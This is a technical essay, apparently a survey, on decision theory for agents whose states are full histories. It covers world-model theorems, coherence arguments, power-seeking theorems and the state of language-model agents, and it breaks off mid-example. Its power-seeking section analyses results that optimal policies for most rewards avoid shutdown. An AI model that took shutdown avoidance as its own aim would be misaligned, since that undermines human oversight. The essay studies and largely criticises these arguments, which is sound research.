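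The horizon should have a fixed end. Suppose the agent in Lattimore and Hutter's example always looks only two steps ahead. At first it can take ½ now or ⅔ on the next step, so it waits. On the next step it compares ⅔ with ¾ and waits again. It keeps waiting forever and collects nothing. An agent that counts only rewards before a fixed date doesn't change its plans in this way.

Learning is also possible if the agent starts with a limited list of hypotheses. *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) assumes that the true environment is one of N known candidates, each of which may depend on the whole history in any way. The usual method of estimating transition probabilities fails because no history occurs twice, so the paper's algorithm tests predictions of total reward instead. It looks for a policy for which two of the remaining candidates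 predict very different rewards, follows that policy for a fixed number of steps, and compares the actual reward with both predictions. It discards a candidate when that candidate's accumulated errors become too large. When the remaining candidates make nearly the same predictions, it follows the policy that is best for one of them.

With high probability, this agent is within ε of optimal on all but about N/(ε²(1 − γ)³) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the corridor, one candidate might reward turning the way the signal pointed, and another turning the opposite way. Each makes a prediction for all 2,048 histories at the fork, so every walk provides evidence about both, whatever the lamps show.

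If the list instead includes every way of assigning a rewarded turn to each of the 2,048 histories, there are 2²⁰⁴⁸ candidates and the guarantee is useless. The guarantee also greatly exaggerates the difficulty, a weakness that Lattimore and colleagues acknowledge for finite MDPs. But even a perfect learner would need at least one walk for each history, because under these hypotheses the result after one sequence of lamps provides no evidence about any other. Lattimore and colleagues show that no finite bound exists for the set of all environments, because for any policy, some environment makes the agent act badly infinitely often.

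Lattimore and colleagues' guarantee doesn't require a communicating environment, because it compares the agent at each step with the best policy from the history it is actually in. Jaksch and colleagues instead measure regret against the best average reward possible from any starting state. An agent that falls into a trap where all rewards are 0 is optimal from then on by the first measure, since no policy could do better there. Lattimore and colleagues consider this a defect of their measure.

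In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), Lattimore and Hutter consider the much larger set of all deterministic environments that a computer program could simulate. They prove that, with geometric discounting, some policy makes the agent's average shortfall tend to zero in every one of them, though no computer program can carry out this policy. Except when it explores, the policy acts optimally for the first environment in a list of these environments that fits the history so far.

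## A worked case: the theorem that general agents contain world models

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent achieves a wide range of goals, its policy contains a *world model*, which they define as an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities with limited error. Anyone who can query the policy can calculate the model from its outputs. The argument runs in the opposite direction to a learning guarantee, which starts from an algorithm and predicts how well it will come to act. The proof depends on visiting the same state many times, so it fails when histories replace states.

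### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the environment is a finite, stationary, communicating and fully observed MDP without rewards and with at least two actions. The agent's policy is deterministic, so the same history and goal always lead to the same action.

Goals take the place of rewards. A simple goal is to reach one of a set of states, or to take a certain action there, either now, on the next step or at any later time. A longer goal is a list of simple goals to achieve in order, and its *depth* is the length of the list. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

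An agent is competent up to depth n with failure rate δ if, for every goal ψ of depth n or less,

P(the agent achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) · max P(a policy achieves ψ)

The maximum is over all policies. If the best policy succeeds 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.5 has to succeed at least 30% of the time.

Let p be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Richens and colleagues prove that, for n greater than 1, the policy of any such agent determines an estimate p̂ with

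|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For any fixed δ below 1, the bound on the error shrinks to zero as n grows. So even an agent with a high failure rate must have an accurate model if that rate doesn't rise on very long goals.

The bound is weak for rare events. At depth 21 with δ = 0, it allows an error of 0.03 for a transition with probability 0.01. A second theorem in the paper shows that agents that care only about the next step need no model. A policy can be optimal for every goal that the next state settles without implying a bound on any transition probability. For example, if all actions had the same effects, every policy would be optimal for such goals, whatever those effects were. The main theorem also does not show whether a competent agent uses its model to plan.

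### Either-or goals

Take the repeated corridor, with position and signal as the state. Let p be the probability that a left turn at the fork, after a left signal, leads to another left signal. The coin is fair, so p = ½, but suppose we don't know this and want to find it out from an agent's policy. The agent starts at the fork after a right signal, and we give it a goal with two options:

- Turn left now. Then visit the fork ten times after a left signal, turn left each time, and get a left signal next on at most k of the ten occasions.
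- Turn right now. Then do the same, but get a left signal next on more than k of the ten occasions.

The first turn has no effect on the later coin tosses. It only commits the agent to one option. The best possible chances of success come from the binomial distribution:

| k | At most k left signals | More than k left signals |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17% | 83% |
| 4 | 38% | 62% |
| 5 | 62% | 38% |
| 6 | 83% | 17% |

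We give the agent the goal once for each k and look only at its first action. A perfect agent turns right when k is 4 or less and left when k is 5 or more. Dividing the switching point, 5, by the number of visits, 10, gives 5/10, the correct value of p.

An agent with δ = 0.5 may choose the worse option if it succeeds at least half as often as the better one. When k is 4 or 5, the worse option succeeds 38% of the time, which is more than half the better option's 62%, so the agent may take either turn. When k is 3 or 6, the worse option succeeds less than half as often as the better one, so the agent can't choose it. The switching point must be 4, 5 or 6, so the estimate is off by at most 0.1. A goal with ten visits has depth 21, with one step for the first turn and two for each visit, and at that depth the theorem's general bound allows an error of 0.22.

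The percentages in the table depend only on p because the agent can always get back to the fork for another try. Richens and colleagues prove in a separate lemma that, in a finite communicating environment, some policy reaches any chosen state from any other with probability 1. If the agent could get stuck on the way back, its choice would also depend on the probability of getting stuck.

### The experiment

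To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. Their agents wandered at random for between 500 and 10,000 steps, built a model from what they saw, and planned with it. A simplified version of the recovery method then estimated the transition probabilities from the policy alone, without access to the agent's model. The mean errors over ten agents at each setting were:

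| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

More experience helped at every depth. Going beyond depth 100 hardly helped, probably because the agent's own model was by then the main source of error.

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its failure rate in the theorem's sense was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee about it. The estimates were still good, and their average error fell roughly as one over the square root of the depth the agent could handle with a low average failure rate. This suggests that the theorem assumes more competence than is necessary. But the agents all had an explicit model already, so the experiment shows that the method can recover such a model from behavior and doesn't test whether agents trained without one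 acquire it.

Later results rely on weaker assumptions about the agent. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) replaces competence at every goal with competence on average over a set of tasks, and derives a partial world model. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, certify one transition at a time, so the agent need not be competent elsewhere. In a small grid world at depth 100, their method guarantees an error of at most 0.67%, compared with 5.31% under the original bound. However, to certify a transition they must already know its true probability or have a good estimate of it. They still require a finite environment in which every state is reachable, and their method uses the same repeated trials.

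### Putting histories in place of states

Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent would have to learn if it couldn't observe the whole state. Treating the full history as the state doesn't extend their theorem to this case, because the theorem requires a finite, communicating environment. An agent that keeps a full record always observes its own history, and the history model of any environment is Markov and stationary, but the model is infinite, and it isn't communicating because no history repeats. Working through the proof shows that no small change would make the theorem apply.

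Suppose the agent is at the fork after a right signal and ten red lamps. Call its history so far h₀. Let h be the later history that continues h₀ with a left turn, a left signal, ten green lamps and the fork. We want to know the probability p that a left turn at the end of h is followed by a left signal.

The goal in the proof requires ten visits to h. No policy can visit h twice, so the highest possible probability of success is 0 for both options, whatever k is. The competence condition becomes 0 ≥ (1 − δ) · 0, which every policy satisfies. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) sets such goals aside as trivially unsatisfiable. The proof by Richens and colleagues also needs at least one option to have a positive chance of success, because otherwise a competent agent need not begin with either of the two first actions.

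If we ran the procedure anyway, the estimate of p would depend on the agent's habits and not on the coin. An agent that always turns left would choose "at most k" every time, giving an estimate of 0, while one that always turns right would give an estimate of 1. Both agents are perfectly competent at these goals.

Asking for a single visit doesn't help. The agent could then turn left now, reach h, turn left there and get no left signal, or it could turn right now, reach h, turn left there and get one. But h contains a left turn as the first action after h₀, so an agent that turns right now can never reach it. Turning left succeeds with probability at most 1/4,096 (½ for the left signal, 1/1,024 for the ten green lamps and ½ for the last toss), but that is still better than zero, so a competent agent has to turn left. It would also have to turn left if the coin gave a left signal 10% or 90%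 of the time, so from its choice we learn only which turn is written in h, which we already knew.

The same thing happens for any history we choose. In the proof, the agent's first action shows its preference. That action becomes part of every later history, so the two options can never concern the same state.

We could let them concern two histories that differ only in the first turn. The agent's choice would then compare a probability in one history with a probability in the other, which would help us find p only if the two probabilities were equal. They are equal in the corridor, but they need not be equal in other environments, and using this equality means treating the two histories as the same situation.

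A more general version of this idea is possible because a goal can specify a set of states. With histories as states, the set could be every history that ends at the fork after a left signal. The agent can visit this set ten times, in a different history each time, and the original proof then recovers p. But choosing this set in effect means choosing a state map that ignores the lamps and all earlier walks. If the coin's bias changed after the hundredth walk, the histories in the set would not all have the same p, and the switching point would reflect a mixture of the two values.

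The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to the history model, because its assumptions cannot hold there. A capable agent in such an environment may still have a world model. An agent that met the competence condition for *every* goal about sets of histories would have to know a great deal, but proving what it knows would take a different argument.

### Agents that remember

The theorem applies to agents that use their history, as long as the environment has ordinary states. Richens and colleagues define a policy as a function from the history and the goal to an action. They need to include the history because an agent pursuing the ten-visit goal has to remember how many visits it has made and how many led to a left signal, and the current state contains neither number.

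An agent in the corridor could keep a record of every walk and base each turn on all of them. If it observes its position and signal, the theorem still covers it, because the environment still has 24 states and the agent returns to each of them. A long memory complicates the policy but doesn't change the environment's states, and the theorem is about the transition probabilities between those states. So reading a long text before each action doesn't by itself exclude a language model. The theorem does require the model's environment to have a finite set of states that the model can observe and return to.

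### Goals about hidden states

In most environments, an agent can't observe the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that receive only observations and may choose their actions at random.

Random choice makes the estimate less precise. An agent that chose between the two options by coin toss would succeed at least half as often as the best policy, but its choices would contain no information about p, so Cifuentes must assume δ < ½. With ten visits, p = ½ and δ = 0.2, the error bound rises from 0.18 for a deterministic agent to 0.39 for a stochastic one.

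The extension to hidden states works because the goals still refer to the true states, even though the agent can't see them. After its first action, an agent can carry out either option by moving at random. In a finite communicating environment, random movement repeatedly brings it to the right state and action, and the goal doesn't penalize delay. So the agent only has to know which option is more likely to succeed.

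Cifuentes calls the result counterintuitive. It holds even if every state looks the same, and the agent can achieve a goal without realizing it. If the goals referred to observations instead of states, an optimal agent might not need to know the transition probabilities. For example, if every state produces the same observation, the agent's actions don't affect what it sees. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false.

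This repair stops using the history as the state and returns to a finite set of hidden states, which can be enormous for a language-model agent. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) gives the example of an agent in a company's digital workspace, where the hidden state may include the contents of millions of files, the settings of many services and the system logs. Someone would have to write goals that specify exact configurations of all these and check when the agent reaches them.

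The agent would also have to be able to return to each configuration. It can't if the logs only grow, because then the hidden state, like a history, never repeats. Even without the logs, there would be too many configurations to revisit by moving at random. If the workspace were just 100 on-off switches, and the agent flipped one at random on each step, it would take about 10³⁰ steps on average to return to a given configuration. Under the theorem, an agent that took this long would still count as successful, but no one could run the test.

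Goals that are much easier to state have the same problem, because they still require the agent to come back. The ten-visit goal covers all 1,024 possible sequences of outcomes, but Cifuentes shows that goals with just two sequences are enough, such as three left signals in a row or five right signals in a row.

### Resetting the environment

Resets are another way to make histories repeat. Goyal and Yadav use them to test repeatedly what follows a given history in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*. They prove that an agent optimal for a rich enough class of goals must encode a predictive model of its observations. This is closer to the purpose of the history construction, because the model predicts what the agent will see next rather than what is hidden.

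An exact history seldom recurs, even with resets, so Goyal and Yadav also accept histories that lead to approximately the same *belief state*, which is the set of probabilities of the possible hidden states given the history. They show that this adds only a small, limited error and exponentially reduces the number of samples needed. In the corridor, the belief "at the fork, signal left" occurs in half of the episodes on average, however many lamps there are. The reduction comes from grouping histories by belief, so the repair is practical to the extent that it stops using the full history as the state.

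A developer could reset a language-model agent by running it in a sandbox, a closed-off copy of a computer system, and starting each run from the same instructions. Two long runs would rarely produce identical text, so the developer would need a way to decide which texts put the agent in the same position. Nobody can calculate the exact belief state for a workspace with millions of files. Outside a sandbox, a reset is often impossible because the people who received the agent's messages will remember them.

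Saving a snapshot of the sandbox and restoring it together with the agent's text would reproduce a history exactly, but it would also fix everything hidden from the agent. Suppose an agent's history implies a 30% chance that an unread file is empty. If the developer restores the snapshot ten times and the agent opens the file each time, it will be empty either every time or never. To measure the 30%, the developer would have to generate the hidden contents afresh for each run while keeping the history the same.

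### Betting after a single history

Nayebi avoids repetition by changing how the agent reveals its preference. After any history, the agent gives a one-bit answer alongside its action, and the environment ignores the answer. A test consists of a fixed series of actions and a set of outcomes, such as "turn left, then get a left signal". The agent bets on whether the outcome will be in that set. Both possible bets concern the same history, and the agent needs to reach it only once, so neither obstacle in the original proof arises.

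One bet at even odds shows only whether the agent's behavior favors a probability above or below ½. Nayebi proves that even a perfect agent's bets on all possible tests can be identical in two environments with different probabilities. The remedy is to have the agent choose between the test and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and to repeat this with different lotteries. With ten lotteries, with chances of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, a perfect agent facing a test with probability 0.73 prefers the test to the first seven, which gives an estimate of 0.7.

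For K lotteries and an average regret of δ̄, measured as a fraction of the best possible success rate, the mean squared error of the estimates is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries, the typical error is at most 0.05 for a perfect agent and 0.15 for one with an average regret of 1%. Nayebi also proves that an agent with low enough regret can't treat two histories alike if they require opposite and confident bets. For example, an agent that has forgotten the signal in the corridor has to bet the same way on "turn left, then get a reward" after both signals, so it wins half the time when it could win every time.

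This result does not rely on return trips, but its assumption is close to its conclusion. An agent that chooses well between every test and every lottery predicts well almost by definition. The theorem by Richens and colleagues is more surprising because it derives a model from goals about reaching particular states.

Nayebi suggests that the method could suit advanced agents in open-ended settings. With a language-model agent, a developer could stop before an action, copy the text so far and ask the copy to choose between a lottery and a bet on what the action will lead to. Using a copy keeps the question and answer out of the agent's own history, where they might change what it does next. The developer could then count how often such bets succeed over many different histories. But regret also depends on how often the best possible bets would have succeeded, which a single outcome after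 each history doesn't show.

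## What optimality rules out when reward can depend on the whole history

The world-model theorem requires competence at every goal in a wide class. Many other arguments about agents start from the much weaker assumption that the agent's behavior is optimal for *some* reward. This assumption excludes most behavior if the environment has few states, but it excludes no deterministic policy if the states are histories.

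### A reward that makes any policy optimal

Let π be a deterministic policy, so that π(h) is the action it selects after history h. Define the reward for taking action a after h as

R(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h)

R(h, a) = 0 otherwise

An agent that follows π receives a reward of 1 on every step, for a discounted total of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). No policy can do better, because no single reward exceeds 1. If another policy has probability q > 0 of first departing from π at step t, its expected total is at least qγᵗ lower. Following π is therefore the only optimal behavior.

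The proof works in every environment. For example, an agent in the repeated corridor could ignore the signal and turn left on prime-numbered walks and right on the rest. It does no better on the original reward than an agent that turns at random, but it is optimal if the reward is instead 1 for each action that fits this pattern.

The reward needs a small change if the agent can prolong an episode. Suppose π quits on the first step but would continue for nine more steps if the agent did not quit. Quitting earns 1, while not quitting and then following π earns 9. Setting all rewards to 0 after the first departure from π removes the advantage of not quitting.

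### The alternating agent

In an environment with a single state and two actions, left and right, no reward that depends only on the current state and action can make alternating between left and right the only optimal behavior. Such a reward is just two numbers, one for each action. If one number is higher, the only optimal behavior is to take that action every time. If they are equal, every behavior is optimal, including alternating.

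When the state is the full history, the reward can depend on how many actions came before. For example, if the reward is 1 for going left after an even number of actions and right after an odd number, and 0 otherwise, the only optimal behavior is to alternate between left and right, starting with left.

The word "only" is needed because a reward that is always 0 makes all behavior optimal in any environment. Calling a behavior "optimal for some reward" is therefore uninformative unless it means that the behavior is better than the alternatives.

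An agent's first ten actions can follow 1,024 patterns. With an endless, discounted future, the choice of state determines how many of them can begin a uniquely optimal course of action:

| What the agent's state contains | Patterns that some reward can single out |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a single state) | 2 |
| The latest action | 6 |
| The full history | 1,024 |

The six patterns in the second row are always left, always right, alternating starting with left, alternating starting with right, one left followed by right forever, and one right followed by left forever. Repeating "left, left, right" is still impossible to single out, because an agent doing so sometimes follows a left with a left and sometimes with a right.

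### Coherence and goals

Some arguments about advanced AI start from coherence, meaning preferences that don't work against each other. An agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples might pay a penny for each swap it likes, and after three swaps it would have its original fruit and three pennies fewer. The von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) theorem shows that an agent whose preferences among gambles meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it maximizes the expected value of some numerical utility. Some writers have inferred from this that a highly capable AI would pursue goals in the world and could come into conflict with people.

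In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that coherence doesn't imply goal-directed behavior, because a utility can depend on the whole history. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* states the objection as two premises, that any behavior maximizes some utility and that not all behavior is goal-directed. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches. A utility of 1 for each twitch makes the robot a perfect maximizer, and nobody can trick it into giving up anything it wants, but it isn't trying to bring anything about. Shah agreed that people may well build goal-directed AI, but that is a prediction about what people will do, and no coherence theorem implies it.

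The *Comment* accepts the argument as technically sound but says it misses an important connection between VNM coherence and goal-directed behavior. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* replies that coherence creates a pressure towards goals. For example, an agent with some goals might get rid of habits that interfere with them. This process can't start in the twitching robot, which has no goals, so the reply applies only to agents that are already partly goal-directed.

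Other defenders of coherence arguments point to training. If developers grade an AI on the outcomes it achieves, a policy that keeps trading fruit in a circle will get low grades, even though some utility function over histories makes it optimal. Competition can have a similar effect. Suppose some students in a pretend stock market care only about making prices match their favorite numbers. Passing up easy profits is consistent with that goal, but they soon run out of money, and traders who want profits then set the prices.

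These replies are plausible, but besides coherence they assume that something selects agents for the outcomes they bring about. Shah's objection doesn't count against an argument that states this assumption. Shah has also accepted that utility maximization is a substantive assumption if we know how the agent would choose in circumstances that never arise, but still denies that coherence alone implies danger.

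### Language models as optimal agents

Language models usually choose their outputs at random, so the reward of 1 for obeying a deterministic policy doesn't cover them. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, prove a result that does. They treat each token, a word or piece of a word, as an action and the text so far as the state. The agent maximizes its reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference model, and a number β sets the weight of the penalty. The best policy then chooses token a in state s with probability

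π*(a | s) = exp((Q*(s, a) − V*(s)) / β)

Q*(s, a) is the best total the agent can expect after choosing a, counting the penalty, and V*(s) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

A language model gives each possible next token a score and turns the scores into probabilities by the same formula. We can therefore treat the scores as Q* and work out a reward for which they would be correct. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that every language model is optimal, in this sense, for some reward. They also prove that, for a fixed reference model and β, the correspondence between rewards and Q* functions is one-to-one.

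Their proof works backwards from the end of the text. If two rewards differ, they differ at some state and action after which they agree on everything that can follow. The future from there is worth the same under both, so the two versions of Q* must differ at that point. The argument requires that the text never return to an earlier state, so the lack of repetition that keeps many learning guarantees from applying is helpful here. Rafailov and colleagues note that the argument fails for MDPs in general. Earlier versions of the correspondence needed a discount factor below 1, which developers seldom use when training language models on human preferences.

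For a model π and a reference model π_ref, one suitable reward is

r(s, a) = β log π(a | s) − β log π_ref(a | s)

With β = 1, a token with probability 0.6 in the model and 0.3 in the reference gets a reward of about 0.69. A token with probability 0.1 in the model and 0.2 in the reference gets about −0.69. This reward restates how the model differs from the reference, much as the reward of 1 for obeying π restates π. An untrained network with random scores has such a reward too, so having one is no evidence that a model has goals, that it represents a reward internally, or that people would endorse the reward. Rafailov and colleagues warn that the reward "may not be smooth or well-behaved".

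With the penalty alone, assuming optimality still rules out some behavior. In the environment with one state, a reward can then single out any fixed mix of left and right, such as 70% left, but not alternation. A reward can single out everything a language model does because the state contains all the text the model bases its choices on.

A second theorem concerns direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers without first training a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the formula for r above can represent any token-by-token reward, apart from differences that affect neither the best policy nor the preferences between complete answers to the same prompt. So the form of DPO doesn't stop it from learning the right reward, but whether it learns that reward depends on the training data.

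Their experiments test what training produces. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the job from entry-level to management. Applied to a model trained with DPO, the formula picked out the altered words and gave the others similar rewards in both versions. This is weak evidence because it was one of a few examples, but the formula could have failed this test, whereas a reward is certain to exist.

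### Power-seeking and the choice of reward

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study which actions are optimal for most rewards in a finite MDP. Their rewards depend only on the state. They define the power of a state as the average, over a range of possible rewards, of what the best policy can earn from there on:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

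Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has power ½. If the agent can stay where it is or move to a second state and stay there, the power is ⅔, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

In their main example, an agent can shut down, enter the room on the left or enter the one on the right, and it can never come back. It can remain forever in any of four states: shutdown, one state in the left room and two in the right room. Turner and colleagues define what "most" rewards favor by taking any reward and considering every way of reassigning its numbers to the states. They prove that at least half of these reassignments make it optimal to avoid shutdown, if the agent maximizes its average reward per step. A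 follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raises this to three-quarters. When all the rewards differ, this is because shutdown has the highest reward of the four states in only a quarter of the reassignments.

The count includes only courses of action that some reward makes uniquely optimal. For example, an agent in the right room could alternate between its two states forever, but staying in the better state is always at least as good, so alternating isn't counted. If reward could depend on the whole history, it could make alternating uniquely optimal, and the count would change.

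Turner worked out in 2021 how much it changes. Suppose an agent first chooses whether to turn a screen off, and then presses one of two buttons on each of ten steps. If the screen is on, one button makes it red and the other green. If it is off, it stays black whatever the agent presses. When all the numbers in a reward differ, the proportion of reassignments that favor "off" is:

| What the reward depends on | Possibilities after "off" | Possibilities after "on" | Reassignments that favor "off" |
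|---|---|---|---|
| The color now showing | 1 | 2 | 1 in 3 |
| The sequence of colors | 1 | 1,024 | 1 in 1,025 |
| The sequence of colors and button presses | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1 in 2 |

The tendency to keep options open is much stronger when reward depends only on observations than when it depends on states. It disappears when reward can also depend on actions, because the agent can still press the buttons in 1,024 ways with the screen off, and a reward can favor any of them. Turner concluded that optimal behavior for typical rewards that depend on both observations and actions looks like random twitching. The proof is for deterministic environments, though Turner expected much the same in random ones.

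The last row of the table matches the history-as-state construction because histories include actions. The theorems on power-seeking therefore give no reason to expect power-seeking when histories replace states, even in a finite episode where all their formal assumptions can hold.

### Who decides what counts as a state?

Turner's *MDPs are not subjective* answers an objection based on this sensitivity. In the objection's example, a student records every action in a blog that nobody reads. Including the blog in the state turns the MDP into a tree in which every state has equal power, although nothing important about the student's situation has changed. Turner replies that the task and the way the agent encodes its observations and actions determine the MDP, so the analyst doesn't get to choose it. For example, it would be false to claim that being caught by the red ghost in the video game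 Pac-Man leads to a vast number of different "game over" states, because the agent doesn't encode them that way.

This settles what the states are once someone has built the agent. But designers still choose the encoding, and if they give the agent its full record as input, its states are histories by Turner's own criterion.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) raises a related difficulty that doesn't involve histories. It replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. In each state, the agent might count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most rewards favor entering it. If one answers that a sensible agent would regard all of Dreamland as much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, and the argument that they will avoid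 shutdown relies on that number.

### Restricting the rewards

The conclusions hold again if the rewards must ignore most of the history, even when the states are still histories. If the reward in the screen example must be the same for any two histories with the same colors, 1 reassignment in 1,025 favors "off", as in the second row of the table. If the reward on each step may depend only on the color now showing, the figure is 1 in 3. The blog makes no difference to a student whose rewards don't depend on it. In the environment with one state, no reward that ignores earlier actions can single out alternation. Restricting the rewards in this way has the same effect as using a small state, so it also needs a justification.

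One possible justification is that real goals are simple, but simplicity doesn't exclude Shah's robot. A reward that assigns unrelated numbers to 2,048 histories takes a long list to write down, but "one point for each twitch" is as short as "one point for each green light". The counting argument also doesn't automatically carry over to simple rewards, because reassigning the numbers of a simple reward can produce a complicated one. In the discussion of Turner's results, a participant offered a proof for simple rewards and later withdrew it as wrong, but still expected something similar to hold in practice.

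Turner also considered rewards that depend only on certain features of a state. The proofs then work only if reassigning the feature weights produces another permitted reward that favors the opposite choice. This can fail even in a symmetrical environment. Suppose an agent on a grid can go left to the point (−1, −1) or right to (1, 1), and its reward is a weighted sum of the two coordinates. It goes left if both weights are negative and right if both are positive. Swapping the weights changes neither choice, so the theorem gives no reason to expect one direction more than the other.

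We also learn little about any particular agent by counting rewards. Thorstad gives the example of an agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less. It shuts itself down, regardless of what it would do if those values were swapped. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reassignments of values may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. To predict behavior from the count, we have to assume something about which rewards are likely.

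Training is the natural place to look for that information, but a trained agent need not pursue the reward used to train it. Turner later called it a serious mistake to equate the two, because rewards in training mainly determine how the network changes. Good results in training also don't determine how an agent will act on new histories. Suppose two agents turn correctly on each of their first million walks in the corridor, but after that one would keep turning correctly and the other would start turning the wrong way. Each is optimal for some reward on histories, and their training records are equally good. To predict that training will produce the first agent, we have to assume that training favors policies that treat new histories like old ones.

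## What the state of a language-model agent is, and what can be checked about it

Rafailov and colleagues define a language model's state as the text so far. This works well for a model that only writes text. But many models now also run commands, search the web and work on tasks so long that software has to delete or summarize earlier text. For such agents, researchers use "state" to mean four different things, and a result that holds for one may not hold for another.

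### Four things called the state

Suppose a language model works as a programmer. The software around it, called the *harness*, sends it text, runs the commands it writes and adds the results to its text.

The *token prefix* is the prompt followed by everything the model has written in reply. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) uses it as the state in an analysis of how developers train models with rewards.

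The *context window* is the text the model receives when it generates its next output. It is the same as the token prefix until the harness cuts or rewrites earlier text. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report by MiniMax, treats an agent's state as the current content of this window.

The *full log* is everything that has passed between the model and its environment, including text the model no longer receives. *AgentOCR* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) stores such a log in external memory and shows the model a compressed image of it.

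The *condition of the outside world* includes files on disk, contents of web pages and what other people remember. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) separates an agent's current state in its environment from the history in its memory, and notes that two steps can have the same current state but different histories.

| Meaning of "state" | Contains deleted text? | Contains unread files? | Is it Markov? |
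|---|---|---|---|
| Token prefix | Nothing has been deleted | No | Yes, if the model only writes text |
| Context window | No | No | It depends on the task and the harness |
| Full log | Yes | No | Yes, if the log is complete |
| Outside world | Only if someone saved it | Yes | Only if the description includes everything that affects what comes next |

### One token at a time

Han and Hu describe the usual way to turn the writing of an answer into an MDP. If x is the prompt and y₀, y₁, … are the tokens of the answer, then

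state sₜ = (x, y₀, …, yₜ₋₁)

action aₜ = yₜ

next state sₜ₊₁ = (x, y₀, …, yₜ)

A special token ends the answer and takes the model to a final state that it never leaves. The reward is 0 for every token except this last one, which earns the score of the whole answer. Rewards are not discounted. For the prompt "2 + 3 =", a model that writes "5" and then the end token takes two actions and gets its reward for the second.

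This is the history-as-state construction in its simplest form, because the environment adds no observations of its own. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that the present state and action determine the next state, so chance enters only through the model's choice of tokens. A developer therefore knows all the transition probabilities before training starts, and a world model of this MDP contains only the rule that each new token goes at the end. The developer still doesn't know how good an unfinished answer is.

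The tokens matter as well as the text, because the same text can correspond to more than one sequence of tokens (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *Agent-R1*). If software saves a run as text and later splits it into tokens again, the new sequence may differ from the one the model wrote. Training would then adjust the model's behavior in states it was never in. *Agent-R1*, a framework for training agents, avoids this by storing the original tokens.

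### One step at a time

Once the model uses tools, the rule that each token it writes goes at the end of the text no longer describes the whole process. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (Pakniyat, 2026) describes an agent that switches between two modes, writing tokens and waiting for a tool. When the agent writes a tool request, it stops, the tool runs, and the harness adds the result to the text. The result depends on a separate environment state, so the text before the request may not determine it.

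Cheng and colleagues treat a whole round of interaction as one step. The model receives a context oₜ and produces an action aₜ, which may contain reasoning, an answer or a request for a tool. The environment returns feedback, a reward and the next context. If zₜ is the record of step t, the rule for the next context is

oₜ₊₁ = C(z₀, z₁, …, zₜ)

The rule C can append the feedback to the old context, select the useful evidence from all earlier steps, or replace earlier steps with a summary. The complete record stays in storage for training, whatever the model receives.

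MiniMax uses a similar design, with the window as the state:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

Here oₜ is the new observation, such as the output of a command. The function f is part of the environment and may change the window in any way. MiniMax trains its models on pairs of a window and an output, so training does not require a record of whether the harness extended, cut or rewrote the context.

The rule C can use the complete record, including text that has left the window. For example, a harness could restore a deleted error message when the same command fails again. The next window would then depend on text missing from the current one. MiniMax's function f can also change the "internal state of the agent loop", which the window need not show. Suppose the harness writes a summary every ten steps but doesn't show the step count in the window. An agent could then have the same window at step 3 and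 step 9. After the same action and observation, it would keep its text at step 3 but get a summary at step 9.

Calling the window the state of an MDP therefore assumes that nothing outside it matters. MiniMax's training method depends less on this assumption than the term "MDP" suggests. It makes an output more or less likely according to the rewards that followed it in the same run. In its basic form, such a method still improves the model when the window isn't Markov, because it uses observed rewards rather than predictions from the window. But it can only search among policies that depend only on the window, and the best of these may be worse than the best policy based on the full log.

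### Same context, different files

Suppose a programming agent has to fix a failing test. The test passes only if a settings file allows 60 seconds for an operation, and the file currently allows 30. In run A, the agent changes the number to 60 and saves the file. In run B, it does the same, then changes the number back to 30.

The window then fills up, and the harness performs *compaction*, replacing part of the context with a shorter summary or deleting it. In both runs the summary is "The time limit may be causing the failure. Next, run the test." The two contexts are now identical, token for token, and the agent runs the test in both.

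P(test passes | context, run the test, log A) = 1

P(test passes | context, run the test, log B) = 0

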